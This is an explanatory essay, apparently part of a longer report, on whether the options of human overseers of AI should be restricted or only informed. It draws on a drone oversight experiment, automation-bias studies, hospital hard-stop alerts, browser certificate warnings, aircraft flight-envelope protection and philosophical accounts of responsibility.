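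An invented example shows why this matters for the choice between strict and lenient support. Suppose people with strict support are right on 90% of menus that contain the right answer, while people with lenient support are right on 87% of those menus and also on 30% of the menus that lack the right answer.

| Menus that contain the right answer | Accuracy with strict support | Accuracy with lenient support |
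|---|---|---|
| 98% | 88.2% | 85.9% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 75.6% |

Strict support is better when more than about 91% of the menus contain the right answer, and worse when fewer do. If only 80% contain it, strict support leads to lower accuracy than the 76% a person might achieve alone. An experiment under stable conditions can therefore favour strict support without showing that it will remain the better choice for years.

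The example also depends on people rescuing 30% of the faulty cases, which may be optimistic. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied this kind of failure in a simulated military task, in which 18 participants decided which units should engage which targets. Some of the automation presented relevant information, and some recommended what to do. People decided faster with reliable automation. When the automation was usually right, its occasional errors reduced people's accuracy more if it recommended actions than if it only informed them, probably because, as in fact-checking, people can check information more easily than a recommendation. When it was wrong more often, both kinds of support reduced accuracy. Eighteen participants are too few to settle the matter.

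Support that only informs can also fail badly. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*, tested automation that helped professional controllers detect conflicts between aircraft. The controllers found conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than without it. Their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect, and weak evidence suggested that missed conflicts were worse than false alarms. Expertise evidently doesn't protect people from faulty information.

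*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) makes the broadest comparison, pooling 18 experiments. It ranks systems by degree of automation, which rises when the machine takes over later stages of the work, such as choosing an action, or does more within a stage. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions.

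This finding suggests a risk in strict support, but only indirectly, because the participants had options that a strict menu might have removed. An experiment can't measure how people cope with a failure unless it leaves them some way of coping. The participants' problem was that they had stopped following the situation closely. Strict support could make this worse, because people have less reason to look for an answer they can't choose. On the other hand, a menu of three answers forces a person to think about which is right, while a single recommendation can be accepted with a click. None of these experiments tested which effect is stronger.

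Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. If they are right, we can learn little about a power station or a fleet of drones from the success of strict menus with photographs or from the failures in simulated tasks. Their view seems too pessimistic about basic limits of attention, which people have in any workplace. But it is a good reason not to assume that the size of an effect, such as the 30% from the wildfire game, will be the same in another job.

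The length of the experiments also matters. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined the first failure after automation had repeatedly worked correctly, and distinguished incorrect advice from missing advice. Participants in the photograph experiment gave about 70 answers each, whereas someone who has used reliable menus all year may become complacent and be much slower to notice a bad one.

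The distinction between incorrect and missing advice also suggests a use for empty menus. A menu that lacks the right answer is incorrect advice that looks like any other menu, whereas an empty menu at least lets the person see that no answer passed the threshold. The photograph experiment sensibly gave people all 16 categories in that case, and a drone could likewise unlock all six buttons.

An employer can also check whether the menus still work by comparing them with the right answers once those are known. If the menus are designed to contain the right answer 95% of the time, about 10 of the next 200 should lack it. If 25 lack it, conditions have almost certainly changed, and the employer should stop enforcing the menus until somebody has recalibrated them.

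## Warnings and blocks in hospitals, web browsers and aircraft

In the menu experiments, a bad choice made someone lose a point for a photograph or a few imaginary trees. Hospitals, browser makers and aircraft manufacturers have had to choose between warning people and blocking them where mistakes do real damage. The doctors and web users are not overseeing an AI system, and the limits on them mostly follow simple rules, so the lessons carry over only in part. But unlike the laboratory experiments, these fields have a record of what happened when a block was wrong.

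### Two alerts about warfarin

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and several common drugs make dangerous bleeding more likely in patients who take it. Hospital ordering software can detect when a doctor is about to prescribe such a pair. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested whether clinicians would heed a warning about warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers more often if they had to respond to it. Half of the 1,963 clinicians saw a standard commercial alert that they could ignore, and the others saw a customised alert that required a response.

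The customised alert made no detectable difference. Clinicians abandoned the order after 25% of the customised alerts (114 of 464) and 28% of the standard ones (154 of 560). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customised alert, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.16. The results are consistent with a modest benefit or a considerable harm, but a dramatic improvement is very unlikely.

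Strom's group also ran a trial with 1,981 clinicians in which the software blocked the order. This time the second drug was trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Penn Medicine, the health system where the trial took place, calls the block a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get around it. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could do so by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. A doctor with any other good reason therefore needed a second person, which makes the block a restriction. In the control group, pharmacists phoned the prescriber to point out the combination, as usual.

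The block greatly increased the share of alerts that led to the desired response, which the researchers defined as the clinician not reordering the drug within ten minutes. The share was 57.2% with the block (111 of 194) and 13.5% in the control group (20 of 148).

However, two patients received the antibiotic late and two received warfarin late, although all four needed treatment immediately. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm, but the ethics board ended the trial after about six months. The board had at first rejected the trial because it considered the block so obviously effective that leaving the control group without it would be unethical.

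At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders, so the block seems to have stopped about 85 more, or roughly 21 for each delay that the researchers found. By the break-even condition for restriction, the block was worthwhile unless a delay was more than about 21 times as bad as an unwanted combination. This figure is rough, because some of those 85 orders may have been justified and four delays are too few to estimate a rate. The block could easily have done more harm than good, because most patients who take both drugs for a few days won't bleed, while three days without an antibiotic can kill someone with pneumonia.

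The doctors had information that the software didn't use, because the block depended only on the two orders and a single accepted reason for combining them. Penn Medicine says about 300 of its patients a year receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. According to HealthExec, a doctor who wanted to treat an existing infection, which is more urgent than preventing one, had to make a phone call.

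The warfarin delays show a different failure. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, lists "inadvertent warfarin discontinuation" among the trial's unintended consequences. Of the 83 orders that clinicians re-entered after a block, 78 were for warfarin. A doctor might have accepted that the two drugs shouldn't be combined without deciding which one the patient could do without. In that case, warfarin was blocked simply because it was ordered second.

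The comparison within each trial is sound, and it suggests that having to justify an order to someone adds a lot to a warning, while having to click something adds little. But the difference between 25% and 57% doesn't isolate the effect of making an alert hard, because the trials used different second drugs, and one control group got an on-screen alert while the other got a call from a pharmacist.

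### Why doctors override alerts

Clinicians override most of the drug alerts they see. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites an analysis of 23 studies in which override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020.

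Many of these overrides were right, which weakens the case for blocks. The share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29% to 100% in the studies that AHRQ cites. In another set of studies, 8% to 83% of alerts were clinically relevant. Where only 8% of alerts are relevant, a doctor who dismisses nine out of ten may be doing a good job, and a block would stop about eleven sound orders for every dangerous one. Doctors' most common reasons for overriding alerts included that the patient already tolerated the drugs, that the benefits outweighed the risks, and that they planned to monitor the patient.

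Better alerts are an alternative to blocks. AHRQ describes a comparison of two commercial alert systems on the same patients. The system that used more of each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and was better at finding dangerous prescriptions.

Warnings that clinicians can override also seem to do some good overall. Bell and colleagues found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing with various computerised alerts. Most of these studies were weak, though, and the better-designed ones were less favourable. Of the 13 randomised trials, 8 reported a benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies.

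*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) is the main review of hard stops in medicine. It defines a hard stop as an alert that the user can't get past at all, or can get past only if a third party overrides it. Four of its 32 studies compared hard stops with soft ones. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that hard stops did better in three of them and about equally well in the fourth, which concerned reminders to renew orders for restraining patients. None of the studies compared how often the two kinds caused adverse events. So there is fairly good evidence that hard stops change behaviour, but almost none on whether they make patients safer than soft stops do.

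Some users also found ways around the hard stops. In one hospital, doctors avoided a template that wouldn't let them finish a note about chemotherapy until they had recorded the aim of the treatment. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that set off the block. This is worse than an override in one respect, because false data misleads the next person who treats the patient, while an override records that somebody disagreed. Where users accepted hard stops, the researchers credited involving users in the design, revising it several times and responding quickly to feedback.

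### Certificate warnings in web browsers

When a browser connects to a secure website, it checks a certificate meant to prove the site's identity. If the check fails, somebody may be intercepting the connection, for example over café wifi, or the site's operator may have set up the server badly. Browsers usually can't tell these cases apart, so they show a warning and let the user decide. If a browser is certain that an attack is under way, it shows an error page that the user can't bypass.

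In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through 33.0% of Firefox's certificate warnings and 70.2% of Chrome's. For malware and phishing warnings, which are almost always correct, the rates were between 9% and 23%. Users evidently heeded the kinds of warnings that were more likely to be correct more often.

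The difference between the browsers had several possible causes. Firefox required three clicks to proceed, while Chrome required one. Firefox also remembered a user's exception by default, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit, and people paid less attention to warnings they saw often. When Google later ran a version of the Firefox warning inside Chrome, the share of warnings that users heeded rose only to 44%, so the design explains only part of the gap.

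Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), then tried to write a warning that would help users understand where the threat came from, which data was at risk and how likely a false alarm was. The new text avoided technical terms and needed about a sixth-grade reading level, compared with eleventh grade for the old one. In 7,537 survey responses, it slightly improved understanding of where the threat came from, but overall understanding stayed low, as it did for the warnings of every other browser they tested.

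The redesign still changed what people did. It showed the safe choice as a bright blue button and put the option to proceed behind a link marked "Advanced". After Google released it in Chrome, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. Felt's slides on the experiment give the share heeded as 30.9% and 32.1% for two of the versions tested and 58.3% for the third. The slides conclude that design works where text fails.

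This result falls between informing and restricting. People could still choose any option, but the gain didn't come from better understanding, so the extra people who turned back did so whether the warning was true or false. An overseer's screen could use the same technique, and an employer who saw fewer dangerous choices might wrongly conclude that the overseers now understood the danger.

### Removing the option to proceed

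Most certificate errors are false alarms. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Wanner, 2015), a short commentary on Google's work, attributes the vast majority to mistakes by site operators and only a very small fraction to attacks. In terms of the argument for restriction, continuing to the site is the dangerous option and a false alarm is an exception case. If 99 of every 100 errors were false alarms, blocking the user at every error would stop 99 legitimate visits for each attack it prevented, and a user who clicked through every warning would be right 99% of the time.

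Yet browsers do block users on many sites, under a standard called HTTP Strict Transport Security. Hodges, Jackson and Barth set it out in RFC 6797 (2012), one of the technical documents that define how the internet works. It has three steps:

1. During a normal secure visit, the website sends the browser an instruction to use only secure connections for a stated period, often a year.
2. The browser stores this instruction and converts any insecure link to the site into a secure one.
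3. If the certificate check fails during that period, the browser ends the connection and offers no way to continue.

The standard calls the last step "no user recourse". Its reasoning is that if users can click through a warning, an attacker can trick them into doing so, and that a site that adopts the standard has accepted the consequences.

The restriction makes sense because each site decides whether to adopt it. Felt and colleagues point out that sites with good security practices, such as banks and email providers, are unlikely to have faulty certificates, so an error on a bank's site should alarm people more than one on an obscure blog. Some users instead think they can ignore warnings on a bank's site because banks are careful. Under the standard, the bank makes this judgement for its users, which makes sense because it knows far more about its own servers than they do.

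Adoption also makes false alarms less common. A website operator whose certificate lapses now loses almost all visitors until it works again, rather than just a few nervous ones, and so has a strong reason to renew it on time. Few limits on an overseer harm the person who imposed them when they go wrong. For example, the person who greys out the "land immediately" option usually doesn't suffer when a battery catches fire.

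The block can't protect someone on a first visit, because the browser hasn't yet received the site's instruction, although browser makers reduce this problem by building in lists of sites that have adopted the standard. A site can cancel the policy by sending a new instruction, but the browser accepts it only over a secure connection without errors, so an operator with a broken certificate has to repair it first. If the browser accepted cancellations over a faulty connection, an attacker could send one too.

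### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Flight-envelope protection keeps an aircraft within the speeds, angles and loads it can withstand. On modern airliners, computers pass the pilot's commands to the moving surfaces of the wings and tail, so a designer can choose what happens when a command would exceed those limits.

Airbus mainly uses hard limits. In normal operation, the pilot of an A330 can't bank beyond 67 degrees or pull the aircraft up with more than 2.5 times the force of gravity. The computers also limit the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, because the wing stalls and loses lift if that angle becomes too large. Boeing chose softer limits for its 777. If the pilot banks past about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder.

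Airbus limits what the pilot can make the aircraft do so that a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about stalling or breaking the aircraft. Without the limit, the pilot would have to hold the aircraft just short of the danger point by feel, in a panic. Boeing lets the pilot exceed its limits because it holds that the pilot has final authority and may face an emergency nobody foresaw, in which damaging the aircraft is better than crashing it.

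Accidents support both approaches. After birds disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 in 2009, Captain Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River and all 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2010) found that the aircraft's protections had let him pull the stick fully back without risking a stall, though they also damped his last attempt to raise the nose. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 recovered from a dive of about 30,000 feet, during which the aircraft underwent about five times the force of gravity, twice the A330's limit. They landed the damaged aircraft safely. But a hard limit on banking might have prevented the dive, which began after an engine lost power and the captain let the aircraft roll over, and this weakens the accident as a case for letting pilots exceed limits.

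### Qantas Flight 72

A protective function can act wrongly when its data is false. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying Qantas Flight 72 from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. In its final report (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the drop to false readings and a flaw in how the flight computers handled them.

The A330 has three units that supply air data, so that the computers can ignore one that fails. One unit began sending brief false values, some of which put the angle of attack at about 50 degrees when it was about 2. When the computers detected such a spike, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, they treated it as valid. This happened, and the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft wasn't stalling.

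The drop threw unrestrained passengers and crew against the ceiling. A second, smaller drop followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The pilots diverted to a remote airfield at Learmonth.

The false data also set off cockpit warnings for both stalling and flying too fast. The pilots could discount these because the aircraft had been cruising normally, but they had no such option with the protection. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, and at first the aircraft didn't respond. This is the clearest case for preferring a warning when the data may be wrong, because a person can disregard a false warning, whereas the computer carries out a false command before anyone can reject it.

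Two things limit what the accident proves. First, the protection moved the aircraft by itself instead of only refusing a pilot's command. A limit that only stopped the pilots from raising the nose too far would not have thrown anyone against the ceiling, so the case is stronger evidence against automatic action than against blocking commands. Second, the failure was very rare. The Bureau knew of no other case of this flaw causing a dive in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, and Airbus changed the method afterwards. Nobody can say how many stalls the same protection prevented during those hours, because a prevented stall leaves no accident to investigate.

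### Exceptions, release and data

The three fields differ most in how often the blocked action was the right one. In the warfarin trial, the four delays came from 194 alerts, so at least about 2% of the blocks affected a patient who needed the drug. The real share was probably higher, because the researchers counted only the cases they found. Exceptions are normal on the web as a whole, and Strict Transport Security is workable because it applies only where site operators expect few of them. Airline pilots hardly ever need to exceed the limits of the aircraft. The hospital had the worst combination, because exceptions were common enough to turn up within months and the software allowed for only one of them.

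Blocks also differ in how fast someone can lift them, and the speed needed depends on the harm of waiting. A customer locked out of a bank's website can usually wait an hour or phone the bank. Doctors in the warfarin trial could also phone a pharmacist, yet some treatment was days late. Being able to lift a block in five minutes doesn't help if nobody realises the patient is going without a drug, so a hospital that blocks an order should also make sure someone follows it up. On Flight 72, the first drop was over before the pilots could have worked out which unit to switch off. The drone's overseer has seven seconds, which is much closer to the pilots' situation than to the doctors'.

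The aircraft's data was by far the most reliable on average, but its failure was the most violent. The hospital's data was accurate but incomplete. Incomplete records can mislead ordinary alerts too. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts for newer blood thinners, 6.6% of alerts (16 of 243) were false for this reason. A doctor can dismiss such an alert in seconds, but if the hospital turned it into a hard stop, each of those 16 errors would hold up a prescription. The browser's check reliably detects a bad certificate but doesn't show whether there is an attacker. That is enough to justify a block for a bank that keeps its certificates in order, but not for most other sites.

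## What restriction does to responsibility, autonomy and skill

Restricting an overseer can harm other people, as when a hospital blocks a prescription that a patient needs, but it can also harm the overseer. An overseer with fewer options may be less responsible for what happens, find the work less meaningful and lose skills they will need if the restriction fails. These effects can make oversight less safe over time, so they matter even to an employer who cares only about preventing accidents.

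### The drone experiment

For the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each person watched ten 40-second flights in which the weather, a technical fault or an obstacle put the drone in danger. A simulated AI then left one, two, four or all six possible actions enabled, depending on the participant's group. In each of the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and it was always enabled. The researchers made a crash unavoidable in the tenth flight so that they could ask everyone about their responsibility for it.

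Participants with one action chose correctly more often than each of the other groups, and they decided faster. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy.

After the final crash, participants rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Faas and colleagues report in *Don't blame me* that participants with one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt less strongly that they had caused the crash or understood it. Having four or six actions instead of two made no significant difference to how responsible participants felt.

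Participants also rated their autonomy and the meaningfulness of the task several times, on the same seven-point scale. Adding up the effects in the researchers' statistical model gives these average ratings:

| Selectable actions | Autonomy, round 1 | Autonomy, round 9 | Meaningfulness, round 1 | Meaningfulness, round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.17 | 4.96 | 4.72 |
| Two | 4.62 | 4.81 | 5.08 | 5.18 |
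| Four | 4.54 | 4.82 | 4.96 | 5.27 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.27 | 5.43 |

From the first round to the ninth, the gap in autonomy between the group with one action and the group with six roughly doubled, and the gap in meaningfulness more than doubled. Motivation, which the researchers measured by asking whether the task was fun, did not differ significantly between the groups.

### What the experiment leaves open

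Anyone who pressed the only enabled button in the first nine rounds saved the drone, so the gain in accuracy was built into the experiment. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that this gain depends on the AI being right.

More surprisingly, people did no better with two actions to choose from than with six, even though guessing would be right half the time with two and a sixth of the time with six. A likely reason is that the researchers shortened the menus by keeping the wrong actions that people in an earlier study had chosen most often. People with two actions therefore had to choose between the right one and a tempting mistake, and the four removed actions were mistakes that fewer people would have made anyway. An AI model that removed the tempting mistakes instead might have raised accuracy and still left people a choice.

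In the first round, participants with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate than those with two, a gap the averages don't show. By the ninth round it had almost disappeared. Fewer options may therefore help beginners, although this is only one of many comparisons in the paper.

The results also do not prove that people with two actions feel as responsible as people with six. With only about 70 people in each group, the study could detect a medium-sized difference but could easily miss a small one.

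One of the two questions about autonomy asked participants whether they were "so restricted by the available actions" that they could hardly make their own decisions. A participant who saw five greyed-out buttons could agree simply because the wording described the screen. The lower ratings for meaningfulness are better evidence that restriction made the task worse.

The biggest gap is that no group saw the AI's judgement with all six buttons enabled. The experiment compares only degrees of restriction, so it can't show whether restriction works better than cognitive support. With a perfect AI, people who saw its top-ranked action highlighted might have been nearly as accurate as those with one button and felt as responsible as those with six.

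### The responsibility objection

The ratings of responsibility bear on an argument against restriction, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they have a sufficient causal connection to it and know enough about the situation.
2. Restricting overseers weakens their causal connection to the outcome.
3. Employers and governments want human overseers partly so that a morally responsible person is in charge.
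4. Restriction therefore defeats part of the purpose of oversight.

The claim that restriction weakens the causal connection is only partly true. If the overseer presses the one enabled button and this saves the drone, they are responsible for saving it. If they ignore the alarm and the drone crashes, they are to blame. But they aren't responsible for the choice of manoeuvre, or for a crash that happens because the wrong button was enabled. So how much restriction reduces the overseer's responsibility depends on which actions it removes. Disabling one obviously dangerous action out of six makes very little difference.

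Restriction can also reduce the overseer's understanding. Someone with a single button has little reason to work out why the drone is in trouble, which fits the lower ratings of understanding in the experiment.

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. It would be perverse to leave out a limit on the overseer that would prevent deaths just so that somebody could be responsible for them. Responsibility may itself reduce risk, since Sterz and colleagues expect overseers who feel accountable to be more attentive. But they also warn that overseers may let a bad output stand if they would have to report an override and can't think of a good explanation for it.

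The objection is more convincing for decisions about people. A rejected job applicant may be owed a decision by someone who considered the application and can explain the result, even if a machine would make slightly fewer mistakes. Few people would care in the same way about who chose "fly left". Faas and colleagues think causal contribution and knowledge may matter less when the aim of oversight is better performance, as long as the overseers know where their responsibility ends.

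### Responsibility without alternatives

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued against the principle of alternate possibilities, according to which people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. If he is right, the lack of an alternative doesn't by itself prevent an overseer with one button from being responsible for pressing it.

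In Harry Frankfurt's best-known example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will force him to do it, by a threat, hypnosis or direct control of his brain. But Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have avoided the action, yet he seems exactly as responsible for it as he would be without Black.

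Now suppose all six of the drone's buttons appear to work, but the drone will fly higher whichever one the overseer presses. The overseer studies the trees, decides to fly higher and presses the button for flying higher. They deserve as much credit for the decision as an overseer whose buttons all work.

Frankfurt proposes that people are not responsible for an action if they did it "only because" they couldn't have done otherwise. On this account, two overseers who press the same button can differ in responsibility. One sees the trees, concludes that the drone has to climb and presses the only enabled button, which they would have chosen anyway. This overseer can be responsible for the manoeuvre. Another who presses the button just because no other is enabled is not responsible. A company could encourage overseers to form their own view by asking them to name an action before it greys out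 any buttons, but this would use up some of the seven seconds.

Frankfurt's argument remains disputed. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that stories about Jones and Black should not persuade anyone who already accepts the commonsense principle to give it up. Frankfurt also admits that Jones keeps an alternative of a kind, because it is up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because of Black.

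Frankfurt may be right about actions, but people mostly blame overseers for failing to prevent harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) discusses Bob, who sees a man being robbed and beaten outside his house and decides that calling the police isn't worth the trouble. Unknown to Bob, every phone in the city is out of order. He may be responsible for not trying to call, but apparently not for failing to call. An overseer whose drone is on fire while "land immediately" is greyed out is in a similar position. They may deserve blame if they ignored the alarm, but not for failing to land.

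Some philosophers think that Frankfurt's argument also applies to omissions. In one example, a lazy lifeguard doesn't consider a rescue, and would have been paralysed by fear if he had. He seems responsible for not trying, although he couldn't have tried. By the same reasoning, a lazy overseer could be responsible for ignoring an alarm that they were incapable of acting on. But being responsible for not trying wouldn't make them responsible for a crash that none of the enabled buttons could have prevented.

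The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish guidance control, which Jones has in Frankfurt's cases because he acts on his own reasons, from regulative control, which requires alternatives. Guidance control may be enough for moral responsibility, but an overseer also needs regulative control, because their job is to change what would otherwise happen. If the drone flies higher whichever button they press, even an overseer with perfect judgement contributes nothing to its safety.

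### Who is responsible for the menu

A defender of restriction can reply that responsibility moves to whoever set the limit, and this is often right. Someone who decides to disable "land immediately" can affect every later flight and has time to study the risks. If a burning drone flies on because of their rule, they are a much better candidate for blame than the overseer who couldn't land it.

The reply works less well when an AI model chooses each menu. The developer and the drone company can know how often the model makes mistakes, but not which buttons it will disable on a given foggy day. They can be responsible for using a model with that error rate, but nobody is responsible for the particular judgement that led to a crash. Faas and colleagues explain that the dominant philosophical accounts limit moral agency to humans with capacities typical of adults, so on those accounts the model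 can't be responsible for it either.

Participants in the drone experiment don't seem to have shifted responsibility to the developer. Those with one action felt less responsible, but the groups did not differ significantly in how responsible they held the developer. The paper's abstract reports no change in the AI's perceived responsibility, but its results section reports a significant difference between one action and six. The main questions about responsibility did not cover the company that would operate the drone.

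Feeling responsible is also different from being responsible. In the tenth round every action crashed the drone, so all the participants were equally powerless. Those with two or more actions still felt more responsible than those with one. They may have believed that another button would have worked, or they may have carried the feeling over from the first nine rounds, when their choices mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that participants felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice, but nobody had one in the round they were asked about, so the appearance of choice was evidently enough. This is a problem for using overseers' feelings to check whether an arrangement is fair, since a company could make its staff feel responsible by giving them options that change nothing.

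### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over it. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation. Elish points out that this can happen unintentionally, for instance because journalists focus on the person closest to the controls.

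One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that helped cool the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes couldn't replace it because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed that they were closed.

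The operators had to infer how much water was in the system from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much and shut off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor. Yet the plant's managers had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

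This case complicates the link between restriction and scapegoating, because nobody had removed the operators' options. They lacked information, and they had the power to switch off the pumps that would have limited the damage. A better display would have helped them, and a hard limit on switching off the pumps might have too. An overseer who doesn't know enough to use their options well can therefore become a moral crumple zone even when every option is available.

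Restriction can also lead an investigator to blame the overseer for the AI's mistake, because an accident log may record which button the overseer pressed but not that the right one was greyed out. The company can prevent this by recording which options were available for each decision and who approved the restriction.

Sometimes an overseer has every option and still can't realistically do the job. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor it and take over in an emergency. Elish uses the case to ask who is to blame when the human's task is to watch a machine that usually drives itself. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may well have deserved some of the blame, because a person can be partly at fault and still be a crumple zone. Elish objects that focusing on the operator hides other people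 who had at least as much control.

### Autonomy at work

Restriction could make an overseer's job worse even if nobody blamed them unfairly. According to self-determination theory, a widely used theory of motivation, people have basic psychological needs for autonomy (having choices and initiating their own actions), competence and relatedness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* combines this theory with a model of good work called SMART, which stands for stimulation, mastery, agency, relatedness and tolerable demands. In this model, control over one's decisions makes work feel more meaningful, which sustains motivation and satisfaction.

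Faas and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which people with more autonomy at work reported more meaningfulness, motivation and satisfaction. They also describe loan officers whose job had been reduced to typing information into an AI system and telling applicants its decisions. The officers began to manipulate the information to influence the decisions again. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

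These cases matter for safety as well as job satisfaction, because overseers may enter false data to get round a limit, as some hospital staff may have done with hard stops. A restriction that protects against inattention could also cause more of it by leaving the overseer bored. A bored overseer may miss the alarm, and disabling dangerous buttons does not prevent that.

However, most of the evidence concerns whole jobs. An airline pilot who can't bank past 67 degrees still makes plenty of decisions on every flight. In the drone experiment, the autonomy reported by people with two actions was much closer to that of people with six than to that of people with one, which also suggests that a modest restriction does little harm. The experiment lasted about 40 minutes, which is too short to show how months of pressing a single button would affect someone's motivation.

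Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous were also more accurate, by about five percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. Faas and colleagues see this as support for the idea that autonomy can improve performance. Success could also have made participants feel more autonomous, since they rated their autonomy after learning whether they had saved the drone.

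Support that only informs can reduce autonomy too. In an earlier experiment that Faas and colleagues describe, people who always saw the AI's advice felt less autonomous but performed better than people who decided for each case whether to reveal it. Faas and colleagues suspect that the second group did worse because they used the mostly accurate advice less often.

Faas and colleagues also cite *Safety and autonomy: A contradiction forever?* (2020), by the work psychologist Gudela Grote, to support the claim that restricting choices can improve safety. Safety and autonomy conflict in an emergency when an overseer is about to press the wrong button. Over a longer period they can support each other, because a motivated overseer is more likely to watch closely. One way to reconcile them is to give overseers a say in which actions the company disables. Overseers then keep some control over their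 work without having dangerous actions available to them.

### Whether restriction is paternalistic

Paternalism usually means interfering with people's choices for their own good without their consent. Motorcycle helmet laws are a standard example. Disabling "land immediately" above a busy street is different because it protects pedestrians. Even John Stuart Mill, who opposed almost all paternalism towards adults, thought society could restrict people's freedom to prevent harm to others.

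The overseer also acts in a professional role. The company owns the drone, and the overseer's authority to land it in a street comes from the job. Employers routinely limit what staff can do alone. A bank that requires two people to open a vault, for example, does not violate a cashier's personal freedom. Overseers have even less reason to object when they ask for the limit themselves, like the one on the night shift who wants the silence button locked.

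Some limits on overseers are paternalistic in the usual sense. A factory might bar its overseer from entering a robot's cage to clear a jam, because the overseer could get hurt. A company might also claim that it disables buttons to spare its staff the guilt of a bad decision. This would be a poor justification, since an adult who accepts a responsible job has presumably accepted the risk of such guilt.

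The charge of paternalism is harder to dismiss under a broader definition. Seana Shiffrin (2000), in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation*, counts it as paternalistic to substitute your judgement for another person's on matters that are legitimately theirs to control, even if you aren't aiming to benefit them. A doctor might reasonably say that choosing a patient's treatment is such a matter, because the hospital hired them for their judgement. A drone overseer with a week of company training has a weaker claim. On this view, restriction is more disrespectful when an employer hires someone for their expertise and then prevents them from using it.

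The more serious ethical complaint is that an overseer may see the right action and be unable to take it. If the drone is on fire and "land immediately" is greyed out, the overseer has to watch an accident they could have prevented. The employer may be justified in accepting this rare case in return for fewer mistakes overall. But it should tell overseers before they take the job that this could happen, and it shouldn't leave them to explain the accident to the victims.

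### Loss of skill

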